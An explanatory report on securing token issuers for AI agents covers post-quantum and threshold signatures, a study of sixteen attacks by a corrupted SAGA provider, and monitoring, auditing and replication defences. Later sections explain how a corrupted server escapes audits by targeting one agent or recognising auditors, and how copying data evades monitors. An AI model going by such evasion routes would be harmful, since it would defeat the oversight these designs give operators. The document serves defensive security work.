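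Despite their size, three separate signatures look like the safest choice at present for an issuer whose verifiers can accept them. Each server runs ordinary ML-DSA on its own key, so the servers don't have to run the discard check together, and the issuer can tell which server sent a bad signature. Verifiers need new software to accept separate signatures, but any move from Ed25519 to ML-DSA requires new software too, and an operator can add the counting rule in the same update.

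### A threshold seal beside ordinary signatures

A dual-gate design from July 2026 for digital asset custody requires both separate signatures and a jointly computed seal for each operation. Each member approves the operation with an ordinary signature of any type. The members also hold Shamir shares of other secrets, and enough of them together can compute the seal. An intruder who steals the required number of signing keys but none of these shares cannot produce the seal. The members can move from ECDSA to ML-DSA by replacing their signing keys, without changing how the seal is computed.

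Checking the seal requires a program written for that purpose, such as a smart contract on a blockchain or a security module that guards a master key. A supplier using a standard JWT library cannot check the seal. The design could suit a company whose agents reach all their tools through one gateway, because the company can program the gateway to check both conditions.

For outside suppliers, the issuer could put a complete ML-DSA key in a security module that signs only after checking the signatures and the seal. The suppliers would receive ordinary tokens. But anyone who extracted the key could forge any token, so the scheme would again depend on one device.

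### Where NIST's threshold call stands

NIST has held three rounds of preliminary proposals, with 26, 10 and 24 entries. Three entries are for threshold ML-DSA: Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported patents or pending patents that may apply. Other teams proposed threshold versions of hash-based signatures and of FALCON, another lattice scheme.

The last preview talks took place on 13 October 2026, and only teams that took part in them may submit full packages. Each package must include a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. Brandão and Peralta require a security level of about 128 bits and a security proof that covers servers that actively break the protocol. After a period of public analysis, NIST plans to write a report on the schemes. The report may recommend further steps but will not be a standard, so a company that wants to finish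 its migration in the first half of 2027 will probably have to do so without a standard for threshold ML-DSA.

### Using two algorithms during the change

An issuer can sign each token with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA while its verifiers switch to ML-DSA. This makes the token only 2% larger than signing with ML-DSA alone. To forge a token, an attacker has to break both algorithms if the verifier requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if it accepts either.

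The second signature also protects against faulty new software. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer behind Ed25519, showed that two kinds of programming error in ML-DSA software let an attacker recover a key in under a second. His attacks do not break the algorithm itself. He estimates that a quarter of ML-DSA libraries will have severe flaws when first released, and argues against using ML-DSA without Ed25519, according to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026).

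The change can proceed in four steps:

1. The issuer publishes an ML-DSA public key beside its Ed25519 key and waits for verifiers to download it, as in any key change.
2. It starts putting both signatures on every token. Older verifiers that cannot read the new format still need a token with only the Ed25519 signature.
3. Each updated verifier starts to require both signatures from a fixed date.
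4. When every verifier has done this, the issuer stops making tokens with only an Ed25519 signature.

A verifier must take this date and the list of required algorithms from its own settings or from the signed key list. If the token could specify them, an attacker who had broken Ed25519 could remove the ML-DSA signature and label the token as an old one.

The administrators' signatures on the key list should move to a quantum-resistant scheme first, because anyone who can forge them can add any key to the list. Using three separate ML-DSA signatures adds only about 10 kB a day for a verifier that downloads the list daily.

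Requiring both signatures also makes it less urgent to split the ML-DSA key. Suppose a 3-of-4 issuer makes its Ed25519 signatures with FROST, and each server holds a complete copy of the same ML-DSA key. A server uses this key only on tokens that already have a valid Ed25519 signature. An intruder who breaks into one server gets the ML-DSA key but still needs two more Ed25519 shares. Someone who can break Ed25519 still needs to steal the ML-DSA key from a server. Any working server can add the second signature, so the second signature does not reduce the issuer's availability.

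This arrangement becomes unsafe once an attacker can break Ed25519, because one stolen copy of the ML-DSA key is then enough to forge tokens. The operator should move to separate ML-DSA signatures, or to a threshold scheme that has withstood more study, without waiting for news of such an attack. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators to build systems that can switch algorithms easily. For an issuer, that means verifiers should be able to add or drop an algorithm through a signed update to the key list, without new software.

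## What protection against corrupted servers costs, and cheaper ways to detect them

A company that replaces one signing machine with a 3-of-4 issuer has to pay for three more servers, and the four servers have to exchange messages before each grant. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru measured the overhead of protecting against corrupted servers in a service that controls contact between AI agents. They also tested two methods with less overhead, which aim to detect a corrupted server soon after it acts rather than stop it from acting.

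### SAGA and its provider

The service, *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), is designed for agents that run on people's own devices and deal with other people's agents. A central provider keeps a register of users and agents. Each user writes a contact policy that lists who may contact their agent and how many times. A policy might allow ten contacts from any calendar agent at one company but fifteen from Alice's. If several rules match, the most specific one applies.

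Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's:

1. Bob has already given the provider a stock of one-time public keys. His agent holds the matching private keys.
2. Alice's agent asks the provider for permission. The provider checks Bob's policy and how many contacts Alice's agent has left, then sends it the address of Bob's agent and one of the one-time keys.
3. Alice's agent presents this key to Bob's agent. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret.
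4. Bob's agent writes a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, encrypts it with the secret and sends it to Alice's agent, which attaches it to every request.

When the token runs out, Alice's agent has to ask the provider for another one-time key.

The provider therefore decides who can get a token, but the receiving agent makes and checks the token. No single key can sign tokens for every agent, so SAGA has no equivalent of the key that Storm-0558 obtained from Microsoft. However, whoever controls the provider can still hand out one-time keys in violation of users' policies.

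Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of misbehaving agent, and it blocked seven. The eighth held a valid token, and SAGA limited it to the time and number of requests the token allowed. The tests assumed that the provider itself follows the protocol.

### Six kinds of harm

Laws and colleagues dropped that assumption and sorted what a corrupted provider can do into six classes. Some of the damage remains after the operator repairs the provider.

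| What the corrupted provider does | What may remain after the repair |
|---|---|
| Keeps legitimate users or agents out | A person may stay locked out, because SAGA allows each person only one account |
| Admits users without checking their identity | The operator may have to check every user again |
| Leaks private data, such as email addresses and passwords | The data stays leaked |
| Ignores or alters owners' changes, such as an order to revoke an agent | Whatever the agent did in the meantime |
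| Allows forbidden contact between agents | Damage to the agent that was contacted |
| Blocks permitted contact | Work that failed in the meantime |

The researchers carried out 16 successful attacks on their own copy of SAGA, at least one in each class. Ordinary replication does not prevent such attacks. Their baseline version of SAGA runs on several servers with Raft, a widely used protocol that keeps the servers' records consistent when some of them crash, provided that no server sends false information.

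### Four designs

With full Byzantine replication, the provider's decision software and its database each run on 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f corrupted ones. Tolerating one corrupted server in each part takes eight servers in total, while Raft needs six to tolerate one crash in each part.

With monitoring, the operator keeps Raft and checks the provider from outside. A trusted proxy records every request and answer. A monitoring program reads the database's files without going through the database software, and matches each change to the request that caused it. It also keeps its own copy of what the database should contain. The program raises an alarm if no request caused a change, if a successful request does not produce the right change within a set time, or if an answer contradicts the contact policy.

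The set time has to be long enough for late records to arrive, or the program raises false alarms, but the longer it is, the longer an attack goes unnoticed. Laws and colleagues used 100 milliseconds, which they calculated would almost eliminate false alarms between the east and west coasts of the United States.

Auditing needs no access to the provider's machines, so users who distrust the operator can do it themselves. An auditor sends test requests with known correct answers. Each cycle has four checks:

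- The auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the provider should refuse.
- The auditor registers an agent, revokes it and tries to reach it, which should fail.
- The auditor registers two agents whose policies forbid contact and tries to connect them, which should also fail.
- The auditor registers two agents whose policies allow contact and tries to connect them, which should work.

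A wrong answer tells the auditor that something in the provider is faulty, but not whether it is the decision software or the database.

The hybrid design divides the agents among separate providers, called shards. High-privilege agents go to a shard with full Byzantine replication, medium-risk agents to a monitored shard, and the rest to shards that tolerate only crashes. If there are ten shards, an intruder who breaks into one can affect only about a tenth of the records.

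A weak shard can still expose a strong one to unverified users. Suppose a weak shard admits a user without an identity check, and the user's agent then contacts a payments agent on the strong shard whose policy accepts anyone at the company. *Sintr* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a database framework in which weakly protected data may influence strongly protected records only after a fixed procedure has checked it against trusted information. The strong shard could likewise repeat the identity check before it accepts an agent from elsewhere.

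### Throughput and waiting time

The table shows how many contact requests each design handled compared with the Raft baseline, and how much time the provider added to each contact.

| Design | Throughput | Seconds per contact |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which tolerates only crashes | 100% | 0.323 |
| Monitoring | about 95% | at most 0.338 |
| Auditing | about 85% | at most 0.338 |
| Full Byzantine replication | about 1% | 2.452 |
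| Hybrid, with one of ten shards fully replicated | – | 0.632 on average |

The figure for auditing comes from a test in which audits made up a quarter of all traffic. Four checks every 15 seconds would take a much smaller share of a busy provider's capacity.

The waiting times look modest compared with the running time of the agents' language models, which was 8.3 seconds for scheduling a meeting, 18.6 for an expense report and 34.3 for co-writing a blog post. With one contact per task, full replication makes the scheduling task about 23% longer and the writing task about 6% longer. The delay matters more for an agent that needs a new permission for every step. An agent that makes 200 payments one after another would wait about eight minutes, compared with about one minute under the baseline.

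The hybrid's figure of 0.632 seconds is an average of two very different waits. Agents on the fully replicated shard wait about 2.5 seconds, and the others wait about 0.4 seconds, including the time spent in the router that directs requests to the right shard.

The protected shard can also be a bottleneck, which the average doesn't show. If one request in ten goes to the protected shard, and that shard has 1% of an ordinary shard's capacity, it reaches its limit when the whole system is handling only a tenth of what one ordinary shard could. To keep the other nine shards at full capacity, the operator would have to limit protected agents to about one in every 900 requests.

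Many companies would still have enough capacity if replication cut a fast service's throughput to 1% of its original level. The prototype registry in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) answers more than 29,000 queries a second. At 1% of that rate, it could still answer 290 a second, while 1,000 agents renewing ten-minute tokens every five minutes would send about 3.3 requests a second.

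### Why the measured cost is not a fixed price

Laws and colleagues ran all the servers as separate containers on one 16-core computer. Replicas on one machine compete for the same processor and disk, which can make replication look slower than on separate machines. But the waiting times are for database replicas that all share a local network, so they leave out the delays between replicas in different cities.

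The choice of database probably matters more. The fully replicated version used BigchainDB, a general-purpose blockchain database, while the baseline used RethinkDB, so the 1% figure reflects both the overhead of tolerating corrupted servers and the difference between the two databases. According to Database of Databases, an online catalogue, BigchainDB's developers abandoned it in 2018 and its code has had no significant update since 2022.

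Newer systems are much faster. *Pesto* (Suri-Payer, Giridharan and colleagues, 2025), a Byzantine-tolerant database, matches the throughput of an unreplicated Postgres database on a standard benchmark of orders and payments. It saves time by not putting all transactions in one order. Its replicas check each transaction for conflicts and do extra work only when they disagree. But Pesto needs 5f + 1 servers to tolerate f corrupted ones, or six servers to tolerate one.

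For requests that do need a common order, *Revisiting Speculative Leaderless Protocols for Low-Latency BFT Replication* (Qian, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that uses synchronised clocks to put requests in the same order on every server without a leader. When that fails, the protocol falls back on a method like PBFT. The paper reports delays below 75 milliseconds between distant servers, at 19,000 requests a second.

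However, a system that is fast in normal operation may be slow when something goes wrong. According to *Ambulance*, a paper on another new protocol, Byzantine-tolerant systems in use today are vulnerable to slowdowns, mainly because of their timeouts. Short timeouts trigger unnecessary changes of leader, and long ones leave the system idle while it waits for a slow server.

In their benchmarks, Laws and colleagues also replicated only the database, which they say accounts for most of the overhead. A complete design must replicate the decision software too. Otherwise a corrupted decision server can approve forbidden contact, and the database servers will all record the approval.

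Li and colleagues found the same gap in several Byzantine-tolerant databases, including Pesto. In these systems, the machines that send transactions run the application's rules, and the database cannot check whether they followed them. Sintr addresses this by having other machines repeat each transaction and sign the result before the database accepts it. In standard benchmarks, this reduced throughput by 3% to 16% and increased delays by 3% to 21%. Short transactions were affected more. When one other machine checked updates to five rows, throughput fell by 15% and delays rose by 33%. Granting a token is also a short transaction, so an issuer should probably expect slowdowns closer to these.

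None of these experiments measured threshold signing. For a rough estimate, suppose an issuer orders a request with PBFT and signs the token with threshold BLS. From the agent's request to the finished token, the process takes six message delays, or 240 milliseconds at 40 milliseconds each, plus a few milliseconds of computing. If this estimate is close, an issuer could protect its spending tokens with about a tenth of the delay that Laws and colleagues measured.

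### How soon an audit detects tampering

Suppose a corrupted provider tampers with each request with probability α, and a check detects tampering with probability q when it occurs. One check then detects the provider with probability αq. If each cycle has m independent checks, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − αq)^m. The chance of detection in a cycle is therefore 1 − (1 − αq)^m, and the average number of cycles needed is one divided by this chance. With a cycle every δ seconds,

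expected time to detection = δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

If four checks run every 15 seconds, 30% of requests are tampered with, and a check always detects tampering in the request it examines (q = 1), the chance of detection per cycle is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The expected time to detection is then 15/0.76, or about 20 seconds.

The table also estimates how many requests the provider tampers with before an audit detects it, if it handles 3.3 requests a second.

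| Share of requests tampered with | Expected time to detection | Requests tampered with by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds | 20 |
| 1% | 6.3 minutes | 13 |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 12 |

An intruder who tampers less often stays hidden for longer but does not get many more false answers out. If each false answer costs the company $500, it will lose $6,000 to $10,000 on average before an audit detects the tampering. Detection can take much longer than average. When the intruder tampers with 1% of answers, it takes about 29 minutes to reach a 99% chance of detection.

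Laws and colleagues tested both methods for a minute against a provider that tampered with 30% of requests. The test left out attacks on identity checks, so only three of the four audit checks could detect anything. With those three, the formula predicts about 3.6 detections in a minute, which matched the audit results. Monitoring detected every attack after a short delay.

The tampering in this test affected all users at random, but a real intruder may target a single agent. If the intruder changes only the answers sent to the payroll agent, the auditor's agents always get correct answers and the formula does not apply. The same is true if the provider can recognise auditors, for example because they send requests exactly every 15 seconds. Auditors therefore need to use ordinary accounts and software and vary the timing of their tests. Monitoring covers every request, so it can detect a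 single false answer to the payroll agent, but it depends on the operator's honesty and on records that the intruder cannot alter.

### Proving which server lied

An alarm does not always identify the corrupted server. Suppose a token issuer uses Raft, and its corrupted leader records a $500 grant for printer parts as log entry 41 on one server and a grant for paper as log entry 41 on another. Raft's rules then allow both grants.

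*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds signatures to Raft so that an auditor can prove misbehaviour. The leader signs a hash that covers each new entry and all the entries before it, and the other servers sign the hash when they store the entry. If two honest servers hold different entries for the same position, the auditor compares their records and finds at least one server that signed contradictory statements. In tests with small messages, the modified Raft reached 87.8% of ordinary Raft's peak throughput and added 44 milliseconds of delay.

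Detection can also work with fewer servers than prevention. *TNIC* (2025) describes a system that needs only f + 1 servers, because one honest server is enough to expose the others. The system detects only faults that affect messages between servers, and it does not stop those faults from taking effect. A corrupted server could, for example, cause honest ones to delete data permanently. In the case of the two grants, the auditor would have proof against the leader, but the agents might already have spent $1,000.

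### What a corrupted server can read

Byzantine replication does not keep data secret. Every database server in the full design holds a copy of the register, so an intruder who breaks into any one of them can read all of it without violating the protocol in a way the other servers could detect. Adding servers makes such a breach more likely. If each server has an independent 1% chance of a break-in per year, the yearly chance that an intruder can read the register is 1% with one server and 3.9% with four.

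A single key share reveals nothing about the signing key, so the key stays secret if one server is corrupted. But a token issuer's servers also need to read the agents' requests, the spending rules and the budgets in order to check the requests. One corrupted server can copy all this and learn, for example, which suppliers a company uses and how much it pays them.

Auditing does not detect a server that copies data either, because the server can still answer every test request correctly. The monitor misses copying too, because it compares requests with changes to the database, and copying changes nothing. The best protection is to give the servers less data. A signing server needs the agent's public key and spending limit, but seldom its owner's email address. If users log in by signing a random challenge instead of sending a password, an intruder has no password to steal.

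### Detection or prevention

For tokens, the choice depends on whether the company can undo what an agent does between the false grant and the alarm. If a corrupted issuer approves an order for $500 of printer parts and the supplier ships the next day, an alarm within seconds leaves time to cancel. Monitoring is probably enough here, and it is much cheaper. It is not enough for a payment to a stranger's account, an email containing a customer list, or the deletion of a database with no backup. For these, several servers should have to agree before the agent gets a token.

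Detection inside the issuer also cannot detect the use of a stolen signing key. If a thief signs tokens on another machine, the monitor has nothing to compare, and the auditor's tests all succeed. To find such tokens, the company has to collect the tokens that verifiers received and look for any that the issuer has no record of granting. The State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion in a similar way, through its access logs. An issuer that relies on monitoring should therefore still split its key.

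An operator can also turn monitoring into prevention by holding back each token until the monitor has matched the request to the right change in the database. With the 100-millisecond limit that Laws and colleagues used, this would delay a normal grant by at most about that long. If the monitor also holds a key share that every valid token requires, an intruder who controls the rest of the issuer cannot bypass the monitor. The monitor then acts as an extra signing server that runs a different program from the others, and the issuer cannot grant any tokens while the monitor is down.
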